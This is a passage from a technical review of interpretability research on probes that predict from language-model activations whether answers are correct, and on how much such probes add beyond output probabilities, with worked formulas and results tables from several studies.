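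Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues first generated answers to questions that their models got right a moderate share of the time, so that they had plenty of both right and wrong answers. They avoided multiple choice because a lucky guess would count as a right answer, and set the temperature to zero so that each question had one fixed answer to grade.

Researchers usually grade an answer by comparing it with a reference, using simple matching rules or another language model. They also have to decide how to treat refusals. Orgad and colleagues left them out, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as wrong. If refusals count as wrong, part of a probe's score may come from predicting refusals, which are easy to spot in the text without a probe.

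Researchers must also choose which layer and token to read. With 32 layers and several possible tokens, some combination will do well on any test set by luck, so they need to make this choice on data separate from the test set. Orgad and colleagues used a validation set. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions only for picking a layer.

Fitting can be as simple as taking two averages. Besides the logistic probe described earlier, there is the difference-of-means probe, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use:

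w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

Here μ_right and μ_wrong are the average activations for right and wrong answers, and μ is the point halfway between them. Suppose activations had only two coordinates and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1). Then w is (2, 0) and μ is (2, 1), so an activation of (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly on the "right" side. The second coordinate has no effect because it is the same in both averages.

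A logistic probe can overfit badly. With 4,096 coordinates and a few hundred examples, it can generally separate the two classes perfectly even if the labels are random. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore compresses each activation to 16 numbers before fitting, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) penalises large weights. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, describes a check called selectivity:

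selectivity = performance(real labels) − performance(random labels)

A probe that does almost as well on random labels as on real ones is mostly memorising. When Azaria and Mitchell ran a version of this comparison, their network fitted 86.4% of the real training labels but only 62.5% of the shuffled ones.

The last step is to test on questions that were not used in the earlier steps. All the activations for a question have to be on the same side of the split, because activations from one chain of reasoning are very similar, and a probe trained on some of them may recognise the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* splits its data this way for that reason.

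### Reading the tokens that carry the answer

Orgad and colleagues studied where in a response the signal is strongest. They let four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral and Llama 3) answer freely on ten datasets. The exact answer tokens are the ones that state the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". Extracting these tokens requires another prompt to a language model, and this extra step can fail.

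These are the AUROCs for linear probes at three positions in the two instruction-tuned models. Winobias tests whether a model can identify which person a pronoun refers to in sentences that may invite gender stereotypes.

| Token read | Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | Mistral 7B, Winobias | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, Winobias | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
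| Last token of response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last token of exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Probing at the exact answer gives the best result in every column, up to 0.18 higher than probing at the last token of the response. The signal is already fairly strong at the end of the question, weakens as the model writes, and peaks at the answer. Earlier studies that probed only the final token, or averaged over the response, may therefore have underestimated what a probe can recover.

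Orgad and colleagues also tested the probes trained on each dataset on the other datasets, where they did much worse. Most scores were above 0.5, but they rarely beat a baseline that used only the output logits. The probes beat it mainly when the two tasks needed similar skills, either recalling facts (trivia, films, questions that combine several facts) or common-sense reasoning.

Two choices in the test favored the probes, which makes their poor transfer more convincing. Each probe used the layer and token that worked best on the dataset it was tested on. The measure was the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a probe that consistently ranked wrong answers above right ones also counted as a success. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific mechanisms for truthfulness. That could explain the poor transfer, but the probes could also have learned peculiarities of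 their training sets.

They also sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question, grouped the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to predict the pattern from a single response. The probes easily identified questions that drew many different answers, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 across the four models. They did much worse at identifying questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67. So the activations contain some information about these consistent errors, which repeated sampling cannot reveal, but these probes recovered little of it.

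In a final experiment, the probe chose one of the 30 answers to each question, which improved accuracy on all three tasks tested. The gain was 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of question, including those the model mostly got wrong but occasionally got right. Comparing the probe with majority voting is unfair for that group, because it includes only questions where one wrong answer appears in at least half of the samples. Still, the probe was choosing among answers to the same question, so it could not have chosen well if it had learned only which questions are hard.

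### Reading the question before any answer exists

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has generated anything. They used TriviaQA for training and six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models on questions not used in training.

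| Test questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
| Which country won an Olympic event | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple sums, such as 5 plus 2 | 0.78–0.86 |
| GSM8K, school maths word problems | 0.50–0.60 |

A direction learned from trivia also predicted whether answers to other factual questions were right, sometimes better than it did on trivia. It was nearly useless on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe this as a failure to generalise to mathematical reasoning, which is accurate if "mathematical reasoning" excludes simple arithmetic, where the direction worked well.

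Probes trained on trivia questions did not transfer to the word problems in GSM8K. Their performance there stayed near chance however large the training set was, while on the factual tasks 160 training examples gave robust results and 2,560 did as well as the full set of 48,540. Probes trained on GSM8K itself predicted success there reasonably well, so these activations do contain a usable signal, but along a different direction.

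On TriviaQA, a classifier given only an embedding of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model, predicted success better than the probe did for five of the six models. Some of the probe's score may therefore reflect how hard the question is. On the three other factual tasks and simple arithmetic, however, the text classifier did worse than the probe in 23 of 24 comparisons. This is fairly good evidence that the probe picks up something that generalizes better than the wording of trivia questions.

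Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" usually scored even lower than questions it answered wrongly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction also measures confidence. They labelled "I don't know" replies as wrong in training, which would explain low scores, but not why the scores were lower than for other wrong answers.

A probe that reads only the question can't distinguish between different answers to it. If a model answers "Canberra" in one sample and "Sydney" in the next, both samples share the same activation at the end of the prompt, so the probe gives them the same score.

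### Predicting whether a program will work

A linear probe predicted whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's first attempt at a programming problem would pass the tests, using the model's activations at the final prompt token, before it had written any code. The probe's AUROC was 0.881 on 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, and none of the nonlinear classifiers did better.

An obvious worry is that long problem statements tend to describe hard problems. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. To find out how much the probe depended on it, the analysis fitted a straight line from prompt length to each coordinate of the activation and kept only the remainder:

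h′_j = h_j − (a_j + b_j × length)

A probe on these remainders still reached 0.842, so the linear effect of length explains little of the result. The correction does not remove other clues to difficulty, such as the type of algorithm a problem requires.

The figure of 0.881 is an average over 50 ways of splitting the tasks, with a spread of 0.008. The small spread shows that the result doesn't depend on a lucky split, but because all 50 splits reuse the same 444 tasks, it is weaker evidence of how the probe would do on a new set of problems.

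Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *Do LLMs Trust the Code They Write?*, instead derived a correctness direction from finished code. They compared activations for pairs of correct and incorrect programs written for the same task, so task difficulty cannot explain the difference within a pair.

### A model may not use what a probe can read

If a simple classifier scores well on held-out questions, it can tell from the activations whether an answer is right, at least for questions like those in the test. The model itself may not use this information, however. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A low score is ambiguous, because the information may be missing or may need a more flexible classifier.

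Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on data where a certain property never varied, so representing the property could not help the model with its task. A probe could still learn to predict the property from the model's activations.

A signal that the model doesn't use can still help flag wrong answers. But whether the model uses the signal matters for claims about how the model works and for attempts to correct its answers by changing its activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating a probe's result as a hypothesis and testing it by altering the activation and observing what happens to the output.

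*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model judged factual statements true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into thousands of learned directions, or features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists.

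Removing 16 of the shared features changed 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The difference was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half. Removing shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%. So the probe put much of its weight on features that had only a small effect on the model's answers.

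Other interventions have had clearer effects. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They averaged its activations over 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones, using only questions it had answered correctly. Adding the resulting vector to the activations made the model abstain less often, and subtracting it made the model abstain more often. But they defined confidence as the gap between the probability of the best answer and that of abstaining, so the vector may partly encode the choice to abstain.

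*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* reports that adding a correctness direction to the activations raised the share of programs that worked on the first try by up to 15.6% in Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and 11.0% in the 7B version. Subtracting the direction lowered the share by up to 12.9% and 11.7%, respectively. However, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) cites earlier work in which directions from probes detected signs of hallucination, but adding those directions to the activations failed to correct the errors.

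## Do activations add anything that output probabilities miss?

A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones is redundant if the output probabilities separate them just as well. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that activations hold information that output probabilities miss. The study tested whether language models store more facts than they express.

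### Ranking answers that a model almost never gives

They needed a definition of knowledge that works for both probes and output scores, so they based it on ranking. Take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question, score both answers with some method S, and count how often the correct one scores higher:

K(question, S) = (pairs with S(correct) > S(incorrect)) / (all pairs)

This is nearly the same as computing AUROC separately for each question, except that K gives no credit for ties. Since both answers in a pair belong to the same question, a method can't get a high K just by detecting which questions are hard.

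Gekhman and colleagues call a scoring method external if it uses only token probabilities, and internal if it can also use activations. They say a model has hidden knowledge if some internal method has a higher average K than every external one.

The researchers tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they collected the model's greedy answer (produced by always taking the most probable token) and 1,000 random samples. Another language model graded these answers against the reference answer. For the 64% of questions where the reference answer was missing from the samples, they added it to the candidates.

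The external scores were the sequence probability, its length-normalised form and P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether an answer is right. The internal score came from a linear probe that reads an activation after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer. No subject or answer in the probe's training questions appeared in the test questions, so memorising facts during training couldn't help it.

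The probe had the highest average K for all three models and all four types of question. On average, it beat the best external score by 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma, or 40% overall. These percentages are relative, so a 40% gap could mean a K of 0.70 instead of 0.50. In a smaller test of Qwen3-32B, with 200 samples per question, the gap was 12.5%.

One of their examples shows how the scores can differ. The question is which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, but BMW has an engine that is also called the B58. These are Gemma's scores for six candidate answers:

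| Answer | Sequence probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and only the probe ranks the correct answer higher in all of them. But K measures only ranking. The probe gives even the best answer a score of 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would reject all six answers, including the two correct ones.

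Most surprisingly, the probe sometimes ranks a correct answer first even though the model practically never produces it. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the samples were all wrong but the probe ranked the added reference answer above every one of them. The figure is 7.2% when limited to questions where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01. This is hard to explain by luck when there are many wrong candidates. However, the probe might partly be responding to the form of the reference answer, since that answer is the only candidate in these sets that the model didn't write.

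The practical gain was small. When the probe chose among the 1,000 samples, average accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the greedy answer and 22.3% for the most probable sample. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, so much of the potential improvement depends on getting the model to produce the right answer. The comparison omits P(True), the best external score in every other test.

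Gekhman and colleagues describe their estimate of hidden knowledge as a lower bound because a better internal method might exist, but a better external method might also exist and would shrink the gap. They trained their probe on labelled answers, while none of the three external scores was trained for the task. The 40% is therefore the advantage of a trained probe over untrained output scores, and it doesn't show that no function of the output could do as well.

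### How the baseline decides the result

The model's written answer is the easiest baseline for activations to beat. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained linear models on activations to estimate economic statistics, using only a few dozen labelled examples. Across language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, these estimates were often more accurate than the figures the language models wrote, especially for less common statistics. But a written answer doesn't include the output probabilities, so these results don't show whether those probabilities would have worked as well as activations.

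Even a baseline that uses probabilities can be weak. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) scored multiple-choice answers in five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters by how far their activations lay along a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers, computed from fifty labelled examples. This method beat cloze scoring, which uses the probability of each option's text, by up to 32.0 percentage points on the factual benchmarks ARC-Challenge and MMLU. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the margin was 38.1 to 51.8 points.

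A gain over cloze scoring, even one this large, is poor evidence that a model's activations contain information about correctness that its outputs lack. Cloze scoring can penalise a correct option for its wording, a problem that lettered options avoid. The direction was also learned from labelled examples, whereas cloze scoring used none.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) traced one apparent case of hidden knowledge to a badly placed threshold. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half contained a single edit that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe, tested on logical structures absent from its training data, had an AUROC of 0.964.

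Villuri and colleagues also looked at the margin, which is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. It needs no training and had an AUROC of 0.887. The margin was usually higher for valid conclusions, but it was above zero for all 1,200. If valid conclusions had margins around 5 and invalid ones around 3, for example, the model would say YES to both even though the margin ranked them correctly. Without the margin, it would seem from the two earlier numbers that the model had worked out the right answers and failed to give them.

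Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0% without changing the model. Villuri and colleagues fitted the threshold on 29 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect, moving the average margin from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost zero.

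The probe still did better than the margin, but its advantage nearly disappeared in larger models:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Advantage of the probe (before rounding) | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's largely because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Applying a fitted threshold to its margin gave 94.2%. A model's written answers can therefore be much worse than the answers read from its output probabilities, and a probe that outperforms the written answers may not outperform those probabilities.

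These figures come from a synthetic task with one-word answers. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness better than a probe did. For the 4B model under strict grading, the text features had an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe had 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which can be detected without reading activations.

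### Removing what confidence already explains

To measure added value, researchers can subtract the part of a probe's signal that output confidence already carries. The standard tool is partial correlation. It fits the probe's score from confidence, fits the target from confidence as well, and correlates what is left over in each. With a single control variable z, the result for a probe score x and a target y is

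r(x, y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose a probe's score correlates with errors at 0.5, and both correlate with low confidence at 0.6. The partial correlation between the score and errors, controlling for confidence, is then (0.5 − 0.36) / 0.64 ≈ 0.22, so confidence accounts for more than half of the original correlation.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) applied this method to probes on 14 models from six families, using ranks instead of raw values. Controlling for the highest next-token probability and the length of the activation vector removed 60.3% of the probe's correlation with the target on average, and between 43.8% and 75.8% for individual models.

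In GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289. Controlling for the distribution's entropy as well reduced it to 0.211, so part of the probe's signal came from the distribution's shape. In a separate check, Carmichael trained a small neural network to predict the target from the last layer's activations and controlled for that prediction too. A correlation of 0.140 remained, which suggests that a middle layer held some information that this network couldn't recover from the last layer.

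The target in these tests is token-level loss, the negative log-probability the model assigned to the token that came next in a passage of Wikipedia text. A true sentence can contain many unexpected words, so a high loss doesn't mean that the model said anything false. The 60.3% result is evidence that probes overlap heavily with confidence, but the figure for factual correctness could be quite different.

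The partial correlation that remained after the controls varied widely between models. It was 0.313 in Mistral 7B and 0.255 in Qwen2.5 7B, but only 0.093 in Llama 3.1 8B, below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as the limit of detection. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B had 0.286.

Carmichael attributes much of the variation to architecture. The best evidence comes from Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data with largely the same procedure. The two sizes with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had partial correlations of about 0.10, while the six other sizes had 0.21 to 0.38. In one of the two, Pythia-1.4B, the signal was present early in training and faded while the model's predictions kept improving. But the results for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B differ by a factor of three, although both models have the same number of layers, number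 of heads and vector size. Training evidently matters as well, so the paper's title overstates the role of architecture.

Carmichael also measured how many errors a probe catches that a confidence monitor misses, when each flags the 20% of cases it scores as worst. The probe was trained only on Wikipedia text and tested on three question-answering datasets. In seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, the errors that only the probe caught made up 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors.

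Random flagging could account for much of this gain. If confidence misses 65% of the errors, a second monitor that flags 20% of cases at random will catch a fifth of those missed errors, or 13% of all errors. On GPT-2, where errors meant tokens with above-median loss, Carmichael calculated a random rate of 13.0%, compared with 14.9% for the probe. There is no such calculation for the question-answering datasets, so the one in eight may include little or no real benefit. A fairer test would also let the confidence monitor flag as many cases as the two monitors flag together.

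The same probe performed close to chance on the fluent falsehoods in TruthfulQA, with AUROCs of 0.499 to 0.568 in three models. This is expected of a probe trained on token loss, because a popular misconception can consist entirely of predictable words.

### Adding activations to a full set of output signals

A more direct approach is to build the best predictor one can from output-side signals, add the activations, and see how much it improves. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, did this for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both instruction-tuned. Their baseline combined five blocks of information:

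- the identity of the answer, such as the letter chosen
- surface features, such as length and format
- the text of the answer
- token probabilities, agreement between samples and, in one task, stated confidence
- the prompt

They trained a linear classifier on each of the five blocks, then trained a final classifier on the five scores, a method known as stacking. The comparison model also received a sixth score, from a linear probe on the activations, but was otherwise the same. They trained the final classifier on scores for examples that the first-level classifiers had not seen in training, because a classifier that had memorised its training data would otherwise have looked more reliable than it was.

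One task was recall. The model had to supply the catalogue identifier for a cybersecurity technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as an error if it contained an identifier that didn't exist. The other task was multiple choice, also on cybersecurity. These are the AUROCs, with the multiple-choice baseline including both the chosen option and the model's full response:

| Task and model | Output baseline | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
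|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Recall, Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.8221 | 0.8292 | 0.8498 | 0.0277 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

The probe had its highest AUROC on recall, 0.94, but the output signals already reached 0.99 there, and the probe added little to them. On the multiple-choice task, the probe was weaker on its own but added about ten times as much to the output signals as it did on recall.

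Part of this contrast comes from the scale, since a baseline at 0.9889 can improve by at most 0.0111. Each of the four gains closes 14% to 17% of the gap between its baseline and a perfect score. Li and colleagues also tried several other ways of reading Qwen's activations in the recall task. The best method turned each identifier into a statement that it exists and probed that statement, which raised the gain to 0.0043.

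The recall baseline may have been unusually strong because the same identifier could appear in both the training and test data, an advantage that wouldn't carry over to other uses. A classifier that saw only the identifiers reached 0.9826 for Qwen, possibly by learning which invented identifiers the model tends to repeat. The test also checks only whether an identifier exists, not whether it is the right one.

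A baseline with fewer inputs made activations look more valuable. In the multiple-choice task, Llama usually explained its choice, and leaving the explanation out of the baseline raised the gain from 0.0387 to 0.0596. Removing token probabilities and sample agreement from both the baseline and the combined predictor also raised the gain, but it made the combined predictor worse. The gain also depended on the type of probe. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network reduced Qwen's multiple-choice gain from 0.0289 (over the baseline with fewer inputs) to 0.0045, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

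Llama-3.1-8B also had the largest gain here, although Carmichael found that activations added almost nothing to confidence in the same model before instruction tuning. Instruction tuning may contribute to this difference, but the prediction targets also differ. Activations may help predict whether a model's answers are right even if they add little about which tokens it will predict badly.

Other attempts at the same comparison have had mixed results. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that activations predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline built from prompt features, a difference within the variation between test folds. On obscure questions, activations did 2.5 points worse.

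*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports a larger gain for Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. On GSM8K, adding activations to length and token confidence raised the AUROC from 0.731 to 0.797. A later check found that the cutoff point for the probed text sometimes depended on the correct answer, and that many answers had counted as wrong only because they hit the token limit. Doubling the limit on a new set of problems raised the share of correct answers from 60.6% to 94.2% (counting only replies with a readable answer), so the original probe may have been predicting which solutions would be too long.

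### A near tie on code

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* compares probes with confidence on working and failing programs for the same problem. It mainly studies diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in or revise many positions over several steps instead of writing from left to right.

For DiffuCoder-7B, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.838 for token entropy. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which generates text from left to right, the probe reached 0.677, compared with 0.703 for the program's log-probability. The DiffuCoder figures cover only 95 programs for 19 problems, far too few to make a difference of 0.004 meaningful. The probe also had an advantage because its score comes from the layer that did best on the test data.

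The probes detected more than programming style. When the researchers made small changes to programs, such as replacing < with <=, probes on DiffuCoder's activations still separated the working versions from the broken ones, with AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.692 on two benchmarks. But the researchers tested probes and confidence separately, so their similar performance doesn't show whether combining them would help.

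### When two models accept the same false claim

If probes and outputs make different mistakes, probes might be particularly useful where one model checks another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using 15 open-weight models of 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They had two models judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one, an error that a checking system can't catch if it relies on disagreement.

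If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate of shared false acceptances is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If the errors were independent, both would occur together at a rate of p₁p₂. The rest is due to correlation. With both error rates at 30% and a correlation of 0.25, the formula gives 9% + 5.25% = 14.25%. Reducing both error rates to 20% with the same correlation gives 4% + 4% = 8%.

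This is close to what happened when Gorbett and colleagues replaced the models' yes/no probabilities with difference-of-means probes. The share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, averaged over pairs of models on five datasets. The part expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation changed little, from 4.0% to 3.7%. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.25 with output probabilities and 0.28 with probes. Probes shared fewer errors because each made fewer errors, and reading activations did not make the two checkers more independent.

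The comparison controls for a bias that would have exaggerated the benefit of using activations. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the models accepted far too many claims, and pairs of models accepted 30.2% of false ones. The researchers therefore moved each model's cut-off until it accepted as many claims as its probe did. This removes the kind of threshold error that Villuri and colleagues found, but the probes still have the advantage that they were trained on labelled claims.

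The improvement was largest on TruthfulQA, where shared false acceptances fell from 21.0% to 10.2%. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, they fell from 20.7% to 12.9%. There was no clear difference on simple, carefully written factual statements, and the probes did slightly worse on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Activations thus seem to help most with popular misconceptions, on which models are often confidently wrong. Armstrong and colleagues' direction also had its largest gains over cloze scoring on TruthfulQA.

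That pattern would matter a lot for detecting confident errors, but training may explain some of it. TruthfulQA consists of questions whose popular answers are wrong. A probe trained on such questions could learn to give low scores to anything that sounds like a common belief, while reading a yes/no probability involves no training that could teach this. Carmichael's probe, which learned nothing about misconceptions, had no such success on the same dataset.

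### When activations add something

Activations can help only if the output probabilities miss something. If a model's answers are useless but its logit margin ranks responses well, a better threshold will recover most of the loss. If the margin is near chance while a probe does well, the model has computed something that its output layer does not reflect, and only access to the activations will help. If both are near chance, the activations contain no signal that a linear probe can find.

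Villuri and colleagues checked the last two possibilities with a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a statement about where it ends up. Every false position was the true end point of another path, so the statement alone gave no clue to whether it was true. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the AUROC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, so neither was much use. For paths of two or three moves, which the model could partly track, it was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe. This gap of 0.118 was the largest in their experiments. On the logic questions, which larger models found easy, the gap was only about 0.01.

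Activations can also help predict things that the answer's probabilities don't measure. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions, check each answer and then try again. For questions where the first answer was wrong and the second was different, they tried to predict whether the second would be right. A combination of the first answer's log-probability, the model's stated confidence and its probabilities when checking the answer had an AUROC of 0.475, no better than guessing. A probe on the activation immediately after the first answer had an AUROC of 0.614.

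That signal is weak, but a serious baseline failed completely. The choice of token may be part of the reason, since the activation after an answer can draw on the whole answer, unlike the answer's own token probabilities.

In the experiments with Ouro-RLTT, a probe used activations from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic questions, before it had stated any answer, to predict whether its eventual answer would be right. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. On a second set of 1,164 questions, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question predicted about as well as the activations. Adding the activations to that combination improved the AUROC by about 0.05, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no improvement.

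Question difficulty didn't fully explain the probe's performance, because the probe ranked the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs of answers to the same question. But a language model trained to read the same 48 tokens as text did about as well, so the information missing from the token probabilities was still present in the text. When several complete answers to a question were available, adding the early probe to their level of agreement didn't measurably improve decisions about when to abstain. Activations are therefore most likely to be useful when an evaluator has only one answer, or only the start of one, and has already made good use of its text and probabilities.

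## What do correctness probes detect, and does it carry over to new tasks?

A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones detects something in the activations that correlates with correctness, but we can't tell from its score what that is. Suppose a probe scores a model's answer about the capital of France high and its answer about the capital of Palau low. The activations may reflect that the model retrieved the first capital and failed to retrieve the second, which would be information about its own answer. They may reflect only that the second question is harder, for this model and for most others. Or the probe may respond to how familiar the subject is, since France appears far more often in training text than Palau.

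If a probe detects how difficult a question is, another model's activations should work about as well, and the probe shouldn't be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. If it detects how familiar the subject is, it should miss errors about famous subjects. The same doubts apply to log-probabilities, because a model may also assign higher probability to its answers when the question is easy or the subject is familiar.

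### Predicting one model's mistakes from another model's activations

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's own activations predict its success better than another model's do. They gave the same questions to instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and read the activation at the last token of the question, before any answer existed. To predict whether Llama would be right, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's activations and others on those of Qwen, Gemma and an embedding model, which turns text into vectors but doesn't answer questions. All of these probes learned from the same labels, Llama's right and wrong answers. The measure was

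advantage = AUROC(own activations) − AUROC(best outside activations)

Three of the datasets test factual recall (TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotPotQA) and two test maths (MATH and GSM1K). The table gives the lowest and highest advantage across the datasets of each kind, with AUROCs averaged over layers. "Disagreements" are questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

| Target model | Factual, all questions | Factual, disagreements | Maths, all questions | Maths, disagreements |
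|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.017 to 0.021 | 0.023 to 0.034 | −0.025 to −0.006 | −0.035 to −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.012 to 0.002 | 0.018 to 0.032 | −0.014 to −0.005 | −0.011 to 0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | 0.015 to 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.000 | −0.060 to −0.004 |

Across all questions, Llama's and Qwen's own activations predicted their success no better than other models' activations did. Gemma's own activations had a small advantage on factual questions, but they were usually also the best outside predictor of Llama's and Qwen's success, so they may just represent questions better.

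Ashuach and colleagues argue that this result supports the difficulty explanation less than it appears to, because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Averaged over pairs of models, both were right or both were wrong on 77% to 83% of questions in the factual datasets, 82% in GSM1K and 72% in MATH. At 80% agreement, a probe that predicted Gemma's results perfectly would also be right about Llama on 80% of questions, without any information specific to Llama. An outside probe can therefore use signs of the outside model's own success to predict the other model's, and the few questions where their results differ have little effect on the overall score.

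They therefore tested the same probes only on disagreements. They did not retrain them on those questions, because a probe could have learned to predict the outside model's result and reverse it. The models' own activations now had a statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset.

Ashuach and colleagues summarise this advantage as about 5%, which is easy to misread. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that a model's own activations close:

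share closed = advantage / (1 − AUROC of best outside activations)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the advantage was 0.034 and the share closed was 6.8%. These two numbers imply an AUROC of about 0.50 for the outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. The same calculation for the other combinations puts the own-activation probes between about 0.50 and 0.57, so the advantage is real but the probes are close to useless on exactly the questions where it appears. (Averaging over layers hides some of it. In a later comparison at the best layer, the advantage for these three models was 0.030 to 0.081.)

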